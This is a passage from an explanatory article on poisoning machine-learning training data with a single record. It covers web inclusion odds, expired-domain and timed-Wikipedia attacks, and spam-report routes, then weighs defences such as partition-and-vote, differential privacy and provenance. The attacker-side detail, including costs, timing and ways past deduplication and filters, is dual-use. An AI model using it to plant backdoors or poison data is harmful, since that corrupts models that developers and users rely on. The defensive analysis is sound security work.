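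Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. An attacker will let the crawlers in. If careful publishers keep blocking them, pages whose owners want AI companies to collect them will make up a growing share of what crawlers can still reach.

### What happens to copies

Most pipelines remove near-copies, which limits how much an attacker can improve the odds by posting the same text in many places. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes an early, aggressive version of this filtering. The pipeline removed documents that were largely the same, such as licences that differed only in the names, and cut any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. The second step would apply to a long enough poisoned paragraph pasted into dozens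 of otherwise different pages.

The usual method of finding near-copies, called MinHash, compares short fingerprints instead of whole documents. In *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual successor to FineWeb, each fingerprint has 14 groups of eight values, calculated from every run of five words in the document. Let $s$ be the overlap between two documents, meaning the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. Each pair of values then agrees with probability $s$, and a whole group agrees with probability $s^8$. The pipeline treats the documents as near-copies if at least one group agrees, which happens with probability

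$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

The method has a 92% chance of catching two documents that overlap by 80%, but only a 5% chance when they overlap by 50%. It therefore catches most close copies but usually misses the same claim written in different words.

Posting many copies of a page helps an attacker more if the pipeline filters pages before it removes near-copies, because each copy then gets its own chance to pass the filters, even though only one survivor is kept. *FineWeb2* removes near-copies first, so fifty copies of a page would be reduced to one before the filters ran.

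Deduplication doesn't always leave only one record. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb removes near-copies within each crawl separately, so a page that stays online for a year could become several records, one from each crawl that saves it. *FineWeb2* also repeats some documents after filtering, depending on how many copies were originally found. A widely copied text may then get extra exposures in training even though its copies were removed.

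### Fifty-nine pages for one record

Suppose that each page an attacker publishes has a 5% chance of inclusion, independently of the others. The chance that all $m$ pages fail is $0.95^m$, so the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1-0.95^m$$

This first reaches 95% when $m$ is 59, because $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.95\approx58.4$. One record in training is therefore not one record published.

With 59 pages, an average of about three get into the training data. The chance that exactly one does is only 15%, and the chance that two or more do is 80%. A real attacker has no reason to insist on exactly one record, but an attacker who did would do best with about 20 pages and would still succeed only 38% of the time. Even if a single record is enough to poison a model, an attacker who uses the web will usually have to place far more than one, and will often end up with several in the training data.

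If we replace the 5% with Graf and colleagues' estimates, the attacker would need about 2,300 pages chosen at random from the crawl, or about 75 pages with comment sections. Automated commenting makes either number feasible. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would take roughly 190,000 random pages, so an attack that needs only one record would be far less work.

The calculation depends heavily on the pages being accepted or rejected independently. A single blocklist entry may remove all 59 pages on one website, and a moderator who notices one strange comment will probably delete the others. A quality filter also tends to treat pages with the same wording alike. If all 59 were always accepted or rejected together, the chance of getting at least one in would still be 5%. Spreading varied pages over unrelated sites makes their outcomes more independent, but it takes more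 work and gives more people a chance to notice.

### Downloadable datasets made of links

Many operators download a public dataset. Its maintainers choose and check the records once, before publication, and may then leave the dataset unchanged for years while new users keep downloading it. One poisoned dataset can therefore affect many separate training runs. Outsiders seem to have no way to change the records after publication.

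*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way an attacker can get a record into training data. The largest image collections are too big, or legally too risky, to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of links with a caption for each image. Each user downloads the images from those links, perhaps years after the maintainers looked at them, and receives whatever the person who now controls the web address chooses to serve. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and anyone can buy them.

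This is how the attacker in the opening section could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 a year. With $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of celebrity faces. Older lists contain more dead links, but new lists have them too. On the day the image collection COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would already have bought the expired domains behind 0.1% of its images, because the list had taken nearly a year to compile and domains had expired in that time.

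A one-record attacker needs just one of these addresses. Anyone who later downloads that part of the list without checking it will then almost certainly get the attacker's record, whereas a record on an ordinary web page is less certain to be included. To see whether anyone still downloaded the lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and returned only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Users rarely downloaded the billion-image lists in full, so the attacker's image would also have to be in the selection they took.

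The captions are part of the published list, so the attacker can't change them or use the method of Carlini and Terzis, who wrote a false caption for a chosen picture. Instead, the attacker has to find an existing caption that wrongly describes the target picture and put the picture at that caption's link. In a simulated attack on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in this way and changed the model's classification of the target 60% of the time. They did not test replacing only one image.

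They also looked for signs that anyone had already done this. In a collection of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one domain whose new owner was serving different pictures, but these were only advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of the altered domains in LAION-400M.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash with each link. A hash is a short code calculated from the image file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. Users can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the downloading tool that made about three quarters of the requests they received. By the 2024 revision of their paper, three newer collections had appeared without hashes.

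Checking also shrinks the dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in the older collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the others had probably just been resized or saved again by their owners. Strict checking would discard about 60% of the available images to exclude a handful of bad ones, which gives users a strong reason to leave the option off.

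### Encyclopaedia snapshots

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. But developers train on snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes on a regular schedule. An edit that is present when the foundation copies an article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live article ten minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the copying followed a predictable order, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They then used 18 months of edits to measure how long editors took to undo bad ones. From these results, and without making any edits themselves, they estimated that a well-timed edit would make it into the English snapshot for at least 6.5% of articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from under 1% to about 25%. The median was 8.2%,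 higher than for English mostly because the copying of smaller editions was easier to predict.

The estimate uses conservative assumptions about timing, but it leaves out the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing thousands of articles. Those obstacles hardly matter to someone who wants to edit only one. However, 6.5% is an average, and a busy article with many watchful editors will be harder to poison than an obscure one.

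An attacker may get more exposures from a Wikipedia edit than from a random web page, because developers sometimes make several passes over small sources that they trust. The expected number of exposures per attempt is the inclusion probability times the number of passes. This is 0.04 for a comment with a 4% chance of inclusion and a single pass, and about 0.2 for a Wikipedia edit with a 6.5% chance if developers make three passes. Both the number of passes over Wikipedia and its share of the training data vary widely between models. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but Carlini and colleagues note that it made up over three quarters of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model.

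They suggested two fixes. The first is to copy the articles in random order. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying is spread randomly over 24 hours, this protects about

$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx90\%$$

of articles from a randomly timed edit. The second is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut what slips through to about a fifth.

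Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but it is hard to tell how much has changed. It published snapshots twice a month until January 2026, when it dropped the second one, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a task on the foundation's public work tracker. This halves an attacker's opportunities to time an edit to a snapshot. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a new export system that reads from a stored copy of the content. It now runs beside the old system, which still produces the file of current articles that many tools rely on. Neither task mentions poisoning. The new system's stated aim is reliability, and it may or may not make timed edits harder.

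Large users can avoid the public schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's data service for companies, offers snapshots at times the customer chooses. An attacker would have trouble guessing those times unless they were as regular as the public schedule was.

### Reports and feedback

The weekly spam filter takes its records from employees' reports and, indirectly, from anyone who can send employees mail. Operators differ in whether they read the reports before training. The filter learns from a report within a week, much faster than by the web route, so the attacker can see fairly soon whether the attack worked and try again if it didn't.

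The 59-page arithmetic applies here too. If the firm bidding for the contract sends its advertisement to 59 employees, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is again 95% and the expected number is again about three. But the company's current filter examines the advertisement first, and if it blocks one copy, it will probably block them all. If the filter has a 50% chance of letting the advertisement through, the chance of at least one report falls to about 48%, and sending more copies can't raise it above 50%.

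If three employees report the same advertisement, the filter trains on three records, unless the operator merges identical reports. An operator who counts how many people report a message has a reason to keep the duplicates, since many independent reports are better evidence of spam than one. By contrast, pipelines for web data routinely remove copies.

Chatbots often let users rate answers, and a developer may turn those ratings into training records. A user controls less of such a record than someone who writes a web page, because the user chooses the question and the rating but the model writes the answer. The developer also decides which ratings to use, and users usually can't find out whether theirs were included.

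### Contractors and internal records

For post-training, developers often pay people to write example answers or to judge which of two answers is better. An attacker has to get hired for this work or persuade someone who already does it to submit the record, and the developer or its supplier knows who submitted each record. New records take effect at the next round of post-training, which the developer schedules.

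The harm one dishonest contractor can do depends on how the developer checks the work. If three people label each item and the majority decides, one of them can't install a wrong label when the other two are right. Zhang and colleagues used this system when they checked Poison Fountain's output for errors. Majority voting works less well for written answers, because each has a single author and two good answers to the same question may share few words. A reviewer can still reject an answer, but has to notice what is wrong with it.

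Outsiders can often create a record in closed internal data, such as a bank's transactions, a hospital's patient files or a company's own mail, even though most practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said that outsiders had no access to their training data. A customer who makes a payment creates a row in the bank's database, and a patient who fills in a form adds to a file. If the operator trains on everything in the database, such a record has a close to 100% chance of being included, and one attempt produces one record.

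With this certainty, the attacker has less control over the record's contents. A bank's software fixes which columns a payment has and limits the values it can contain. Those limits would block the enormous record that the proof for linear classifiers requires when no column is free. The customer probably can't set the label either, since the bank determines later which payments were fraudulent. The bank may retrain its model every night or once a year, and outsiders can't know which.

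### Access and weight

The web is open to everyone, but a single page in it counts for very little. Smaller collections are harder to reach, but each record in them has more weight. One way to compare them is to multiply the inclusion probability by the record's share of the training update in which it appears. Take a comment with a 4% chance of inclusion in a run with 1,024 texts per update, like the Pythia experiments, and a feedback record with a 1% chance in a run with eight per update, like those of Sun and colleagues:

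$$0.04\times\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx0.00004\qquad\qquad 0.01\times\tfrac18\approx0.00125$$

The feedback record has about 30 times the expected influence on training, even though it is only a quarter as likely to be included. Developers also tend to make more passes over a small training set, which widens the gap.

This compares how much each record influences the model, not how likely the attack is to succeed. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning formula suggests that one record may have almost no effect even in a small dataset. A narrow target, such as the few young children in Koh and Liang's hospital data, helps the attacker more than a small dataset does.

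A single record that gets into training data through the web can reach many models, which is an advantage of that route. Everyone who trains on the relevant part of FineWeb trains on the Nepenthes page, while a false spam report affects only the filter of the company that received it. The web therefore suits an attacker who doesn't care which model is affected. The firm bidding for the contract needs to affect one particular company's filter, so it has to use whatever route leads there.

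The routes also differ in what the attacker can find out afterwards. When a dataset is public, anyone can search it for their own page, as Zhang and colleagues did, and publish more if it isn't there. AI companies that run their own crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep. An attacker who targets one of their models would have to wait for its release and test it. If the attack had failed, they couldn't easily tell whether the record was missing from the training data or was included but had no effect.

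## Which defences would catch a lone record

An operator can still stop a malicious record that has entered the training data. One way is to find the record and delete it before training, but this fails when the record looks ordinary. The other is to train or run the model so that no single record has much effect. This works even against records that nobody would suspect, but it also reduces the effect of useful records.

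### Methods that look for a group

Many detection methods rely on poisoned records resembling one another. Activation clustering runs all the records of a class through the trained network, collects the outputs of its last hidden layer and splits the records into two clusters. Several hundred records with the same trigger tend to form a cluster of their own. The spectral signatures method uses the same outputs, finds the direction in which they vary most, and removes the records farthest out along it.

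A single record has little effect on either calculation. Suppose that poisoned records make up a share $q$ of a class, and that their average lies a distance $\Delta$ from the average of the clean records. Along the line between the two averages, they add

$$q(1-q)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variance. In a class of 5,000 records, 500 poisoned ones add as much variance as the clean data already have if they lie 3.3 standard deviations away. One poisoned record would have to lie about 71 standard deviations away to do the same. A similar calculation for activation clustering, assuming bell-shaped data, gives about 56. A record that far out would fail a much simpler check.

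Some newer methods also rely on poisoned records being close together. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, designed four defences against an attack that makes a model less accurate by adding many similar records. One defence measures each record's average distance to the nearest 10% of the dataset and flags the record if that distance is unusually small. It found every poisoned record in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. The same rule would miss a lone poisoned record far from everything else, because it treats a large distance as a sign that a record is clean.

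Another defence compares each record with the average of each class, which doesn't require a group of poisoned records. It could probably flag a typical cat picture labelled "dog". But a mislabelled picture of a rare kind may be far from both averages, and a single record has the most effect on rare kinds.

### Impossible values and unusual ones

A lone record far outside the normal range is easy to catch. In an example with 1,000 records and 784 columns, the proof for linear classifiers requires a poisoned record about 170 times as long as the longest clean one. If the longest clean record has length 1, no clean value can exceed 1, while the poisoned record's values would typically be around 6. An operator who knows the permitted range of each column can reject such a record without a statistical test.

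If the valid range is unknown, the operator can flag values that lie many standard deviations from the average. An extreme value also increases the standard deviation, which makes it look less extreme. In a set of ten numbers, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the average, so a threshold of three would flag nothing. In a set of 1,001, the limit is about 32, so this effect doesn't hide a single extreme record. A large group of extreme records would be harder to detect this way.

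Many operators also rescale every record to the same length for reasons unrelated to security. This shrinks an enormous record to normal size, so the proof's guarantee no longer holds, even if nobody notices the record.

Range checks are much weaker against a record of ordinary length, which Peinemann and colleagues used on three of their seven datasets. Checking each column separately might still catch some of these records, because about half the numbers in a random direction are negative, and some values, such as the word counts of an email, can't be. An attacker can avoid this problem by using only valid values. The message "quincunx quincunx", which planted a backdoor in the linear spam filter, is short and contains only a valid word.

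Dropping rare words does stop that message. Operators of text classifiers often exclude any word that occurs in fewer than, say, five messages. This removes the column for "quincunx" before training, so the attacker needs five records instead of one. However, the filter can then no longer learn from rare names, including useful ones.

Defining outliers loosely also means flagging far more clean records than poisoned ones, because poisoned records are so scarce. In a set of a million records with one poisoned record, a test that catches 99% of poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 10,000 clean records. Nobody will read them all carefully, so the operator has to delete everything flagged or ignore the flags. Deleting 1% of the data at random would do little harm, but the flagged records would be the most unusual ones. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, they might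 include all four of the remaining young children.

### Records that make the model worse

An operator can instead judge a record by its effect on the model, as Nelson and colleagues did when they rejected messages that made a spam filter less accurate. This method suits records that do broad damage, such as Hoang's.

Testing whether a record lowers accuracy on clean messages is poorly suited to catching backdoors, since the backdoor in the unused column has no effect on that accuracy. The very long record should do little damage either, so a record that fails the simplest range check can pass this test, which takes far more computation.

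Even a real drop in accuracy can be hard to recognise. On Spambase, an earlier version of the attack reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, but an accuracy of 83% measured on 1,000 messages has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Testing the filters trained with and without the record on the same messages makes the comparison more precise. However, legitimate records also raise and lower accuracy slightly, so a threshold low enough to catch the poisoned record would reject many legitimate ones. The operator also has to train another model for each record, which is feasible for a small spam filter but not for a large language model.

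### Clipping inputs when the model is in use

Limiting the size of inputs might disable a backdoor whose trigger is unusually large. Peinemann and colleagues did not test this, but the geometry of their attack shows roughly what would happen.

Shrinking the whole input to a permitted length would not protect the models in the proofs. These models' output shrinks in proportion to the input, so a positive score stays positive and the input stays in the attacker's class. Most real networks have constant terms, so shrinking the input could change some of their answers, though not necessarily for the better.

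Limiting each value separately is more promising, because it changes the input's direction as well as its length. In the spam filter example, "quincunx" had a weight of 0.5 and the trigger repeated the word six times. If the operator caps each word's count at that word's highest count in the training data, the cap for "quincunx" is two, which comes from the poisoned record. The trigger can then raise a score by only $2\times0.5=1$, which is enough to get a junk message past the filter if it scored between −1 and 0, but not if it scored −3. If the operator had set the caps from older data without the poisoned record, the cap would have been zero and the trigger would have had no effect.

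Image files already limit how large an input can be, because they can't store a pixel brighter than white. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a mid-grey image has a length of about 28, so the trigger's length would be at least 110. It could not fit in an ordinary file, since even an all-white image has a length of only about 55. Cutting each pixel back to the permitted range would leave black and coloured static with, by a rough calculation, at most a fifth of the trigger's original strength. Whether that would still activate the backdoor depends on how strongly the network had learned it.

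On Spambase, the trigger was no longer than the longest clean record, so a limit on length would not have affected it. Clipping is also irrelevant to targeted poisoning, where the attacker does not change the input.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that a stated number of malicious records can't change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation is one of the simplest. The operator divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote for every input. Each record is in only one part, so it can influence only one model.

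Suppose that 100 models vote 60 to 40 to classify a message as legitimate. The attacker adds a record, and in the worst case it turns one of the 60 models. The vote becomes 59 to 41, and the answer doesn't change. In general, if the winning answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, no set of $m$ added or removed records can change the result as long as

$$m\le\frac{v_1-v_2-t}{2}$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A 60–40 vote is therefore safe against nine records, or ten if the winner also wins ties. Protection against a lone record takes a lead of two votes, or three if ties go the other way.

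The guarantee doesn't depend on what the record contains. A record a million times as long as any other would still affect only one vote. The operator doesn't need a clean copy of the data either, because a vote of 60 to 40 on the actual data means removing any one record would leave the answer unchanged.

The proof depends on how the records are divided and how the models are trained. The software computes a number from each record's contents and uses it to choose the part, so adding a record doesn't move any others. If it assigned records by their position in a list, inserting one could move all the later records into different parts. Each model's training must also be repeatable, with the same starting weights and a fixed rule for ordering the records. Otherwise, models trained without the malicious record could change their votes by chance.

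The guarantee covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't have worked without poisoning, as Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. A large enough trigger can change a clean linear model's answer, as seems to have happened in one of the Spambase runs. Voting doesn't help if all 100 clean models have the same weakness.

### The price of a vote

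Each model learns from less data, so its accuracy is lower. Wang and Feizi measured the drop on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. They made each model narrower as the number of models grew, so that total training time fell.

| Models | Correct first guess | Correct answer among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
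| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

With 16 models, each trains on only about 80 pictures per class. Accuracy drops much less on the easier task of including the right answer among 100 guesses. One suggested rule of thumb is to divide the size of the dataset by the number of records a model needs for good accuracy. If 10,000 messages are enough to train a good spam filter, an operator with a million messages could train about 100 models. An operator who worries only about lone records could use just three, but would be protected only when all three agreed.

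In practice, voting can protect against more poisoned records than the proof covers. One test used 32 training pictures marked with a large black square and all given the same wrong label. The backdoor worked on 70% of test pictures with a single model and on 23% with 16 models. Each of the 16 models received only about two of the poisoned pictures on average, which was often too few to teach it the backdoor.

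Dividing the training data among several models puts a lone malicious record in only one model's training set. That model is probably easier to poison than a model trained on everything, because its training set has far fewer clean records. The defence works because the other models outvote it.

Splitting the data among 100 models that vote on each prediction also suppresses useful lone records. If the four young children in the hospital data ended up in four different parts, 96 of the 100 models would have no example of a young child. An accurate model needs to learn from some lone examples, as Feldman argued, and this method is designed to prevent that.

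### The lethal dose

A better defence might avoid this trade-off, but there may be a limit on how far any defence can go. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the limit depends on how much clean data the task requires. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean records to answer a particular question reliably. Then, they conjecture, no method can stay reliable on a training set of $N$ records if the number of poisoned ones is much more than

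$$\frac{N}{n}$$

The conjecture gives this number only up to a constant factor. The reasoning is that a random sample of $n$ records from the set would contain about one poisoned record on average, so the learner might no longer find enough clean data.

The lethal dose conjecture has been proved for several simplified tasks. In one, the inputs are unrelated, so the learner can only memorise the right label for each. With $m$ possible inputs, a training set of $N$ records contains each input about $N/m$ times. An attacker who can tamper with those records controls all the information the learner could have about that input. If each input occurs about once, the lethal dose is about one record.

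The conjecture applies to each question separately. If a common kind of message takes 1,000 examples to learn, a training set of a million records could tolerate roughly 1,000 poisoned ones. For a kind so rare that it appears only once in a million records, the limit is about one. If the conjecture is right, no defence can reliably block a lone false example while still letting the model learn from a lone genuine one.

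The attacker in the conjecture is stronger than the one considered here, because they know what clean data generally look like and can remove records as well as add them. If the training set contains one true record about an input and an attacker can only add a false one, the learner can at best guess between them, which is still a serious loss of reliability.

The conjecture also implies that voting is close to the best possible defence if each model learns efficiently enough. Wang and colleagues made the models learn more efficiently by training them on altered copies of each picture. This doubled the number of poisoned records that the guarantee covered on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

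### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a published result from revealing anyone's personal data. To hide whether a particular record was in the data, a method must limit how much that record can change the result, so it also protects against poisoning.

Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set of outcomes $S$,

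$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply a probability, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small extra allowance. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, such as "it sends the competitor's bid to the junk folder".

With $\varepsilon=2$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.39. If the filter would junk the bid in 0.1% of training runs without the malicious record, adding that record can raise the rate to at most about 0.74% plus $\delta$. This limit holds even if the attacker knows all the other records and has unlimited time to design the malicious one.

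The usual defence shortens any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds up the results, and adds random noise to the total before each update. In the earlier example with one malicious worker among ten, limiting every number to a size of 1 would have kept the average at 0.8 instead of −5. The limit alone isn't enough, because in an unused direction no other gradients offset the malicious record's, so even small updates could add up. The noise makes their effect hard to distinguish from chance.

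The guarantee is weak for outcomes that were already likely. If a clean model would make the mistake 20% of the time, multiplying by 7.39 gives 148%, which is no limit. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome, a correct answer, gives a slightly better bound: the chance of a correct answer must stay above roughly $0.8/7.39$, or 11%, so the chance of the mistake can rise to at most 89%. The targets that clean models often misclassify were already among the easiest to attack, and differential privacy protects them least.

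Small increases also add up for an attacker with many possible targets. Over 100 independent targets, raising the chance on each from 0.1% to 0.74% raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 52%. That increase is an upper limit, and the effect of a real record may be much smaller.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers one unit of data, which the operator defines. If an attacker controls two units, the factor is squared. With $\varepsilon=2$, two units can raise a probability by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and three by $e^6$, or about 403. An outcome with a 0.1% chance could then reach about 5.5% with two units and 40% with three, not counting the allowance for $\delta$.

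This matters for documents because training software splits them up and sometimes repeats them. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens. If the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, a document of that length spans two or three units. The guarantee against one malicious document is then much weaker than the headline value of $\varepsilon$ suggests.

### A language model trained this way

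Google tested differential privacy at a realistic scale with VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they used differential privacy throughout pretraining, on the same 13 trillion tokens of text as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2 27B. They describe VaultGemma as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. The privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

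Google states that repeated sequences count as separate units. Its sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although it used documents from most sources fewer than three times. Seven copies would raise the allowed factor to $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, which makes the limit meaningless for almost any outcome. Because the repetition came from Google's sampling, an attacker could benefit from it by submitting the document only once.

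The settings give a rough idea of why a lone sequence has so little effect. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 updates. By those figures, the average sequence took part in about four updates. In each one, it could push the weights by at most one unit, meaning the length limit for gradients. The software added noise of about 0.61 units in every direction at every update, which accumulates to about 194 units over the whole run. Four pushes of one unit would disappear in that much noise. (This ignores changes in step size and the pull of the other text.)

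The model's quality suffered considerably. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

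VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training currently gives about the quality of ordinary models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 is inexact because the two models also differ in other ways. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found a loss of factual accuracy. On questions about AI, VaultGemma had an average factual score of 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. The particularly large drop in general knowledge would be expected if many facts appear in only a few documents, but these tests can't establish the cause.

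Sinha and colleagues tested memorisation but not poisoning. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training texts and found no case in which it completed the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that this check probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. They accept that the result is consistent with the guarantee for single records, so the dispute is no evidence that one sequence can get around that guarantee.

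Differential privacy protects only the stages of training that use it. If a developer uses it only for fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned in pretraining, and private pretraining doesn't limit the effect of a malicious record in later fine-tuning.

### Knowing where a record came from

File hashes stop an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces a picture, if users check them. They don't catch a page that was malicious from the start, because its hash will match.

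Provenance records cover more of a record's history, including who submitted it, when it arrived and what the operator did to it afterwards. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in four countries, recommends keeping this history in a signed log that permits additions but no later changes. Such a log doesn't show whether a record is honest. It would correctly list an employee as the source of the false spam report. It helps mainly by making a suspicious record easier to find and remove later.

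For data from the open web, the agencies suggest requiring agreement between sources. For example, a developer might accept a picture with its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. This would almost certainly exclude a lone record, since no other source would support it, but it would also exclude every true statement that appears in only one place. The developer would also have to count the copies before deduplication removes them.

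### Testing the model and tracing a fault

Tests of a finished model reveal a backdoor only if they include the trigger, and they reveal targeted poisoning only if they include the target. Trying every trigger is infeasible for a language model. VaultGemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, for example, allows about 17 quadrillion three-token sequences.

Simple models are easier to examine. An operator can list every weight in a linear spam filter and pick out the large ones that depend on a single message. These would include the weight on "quincunx", probably among many harmless names. For neural networks, researchers can search for a small change that moves many inputs into the same class. But the triggers in the experiments with one record could be larger than the images, and a clean network may also respond to changes of that size.

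The search becomes much easier once someone notices a fault, because the operator then knows which input to test. For example, if the company finds the competitor's bid in the junk folder, it can retrain the filter with different records left out and see which removals let the bid through.

If a single record is responsible and removing clean records doesn't change how the filter treats the bid, the operator can remove half the suspect records, retrain, and see which half contains the record responsible. Repeating this takes about 14 rounds for 10,000 records. If the filter worked correctly last week and a provenance log shows that the company has added only 200 reports since, eight rounds are enough. Real searches will be messier, because training is partly random and several records may contribute to one mistake.

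Retraining a large model to test each record isn't feasible. The operator can instead use influence functions, as Koh and Liang did, to list suspect records. The method's errors about extreme records matter less here, since exaggerating a record's effect only moves it up the list. But for a network with billions of weights, even these estimates become rough and take a lot of computation, and the operator still has to retrain or correct the model after finding the record.

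All of this depends on someone noticing the fault. If a bid stays in the junk folder until the contract is signed, the company has nothing to trace.

### What the official guidance covers

The joint guide from the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners recommends most of the measures above, including hashes, checks for unusual data, votes among several models and, where practical, differential privacy. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, but doesn't require them to follow it.

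Some of the advice from the NSA and its partners suits large attacks better than small ones. They suggest adding more clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, but that does little against a trigger that never occurs in clean data. They also advise operators to watch a model's performance over time, because sudden, dramatic changes are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor from a lone record may produce no visible change until the attacker uses it.

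The agencies call removing malicious data at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web data properly not to use it until better means of establishing trust exist.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a broader reference work, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), which classifies attacks and defences. NIST has since posted corrections to it. When NIST announced an earlier edition, it warned that developers have no foolproof defence. The joint guide still seems to be current, since the trade publication ExecutiveGov cites it in an article promoting a February 2027 conference.

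The best evidence that recommended defences are actually used is for routine steps. FineWeb and similar datasets come with published filters and methods for removing copies, and at least six image datasets include file hashes, although users don't have to check them. Google has trained and released a language model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. It has also released the software tools, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*. This doesn't show that Google's main commercial models use the method, and the loss of quality is a good reason to doubt that they do. The evidence here for partition-and-vote training comes from research datasets, not products.

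| Defence | Effect on a lone record | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for groups of similar records | Very little, unless the record is extreme | Extra computation and false alarms |
| Range and outlier checks | Catch extreme or impossible values, but miss ordinary ones | Cheap, but may remove rare, useful records |
| Requiring several records or sources to agree | Removes anything that only one record supports | Loses rare information |
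| Rejecting records that reduce accuracy | Catches broad damage, but misses most backdoors and targeted attacks | One extra training run per record |
| Clipping values at the time of use | Weakens large triggers, with no effect on small ones or on targeted poisoning | Very cheap, but distorts some legitimate inputs |
| Partition-and-vote training | Changes at most one vote | Lower accuracy and slower predictions |
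| Differential privacy | Limits any rise in an outcome's probability, but gives little protection if the outcome was already likely | A large loss of quality at present |
| File hashes | Detect a file that someone replaced, but not one that was always malicious | Rejects files that owners have harmlessly resaved |
| Provenance records | Don't stop the record, but make it easier to find | Careful record-keeping |
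| Tests of the trained model | Find the fault only if they include the trigger or target | Grows with the number of inputs tested |
| Tracing a fault to its source | Can identify the record after someone notices the harm | Repeated training, or rough estimates for large models |

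## One document in a system that looks things up

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the technique behind chatbots that search a retrieval corpus before they answer.

Suppose the company with the spam filter also has an assistant that answers employees' questions from a store of product brochures, and that any supplier can upload a brochure. An employee asks whether a competing bidder's pump has ever been recalled. The system then works in three steps:

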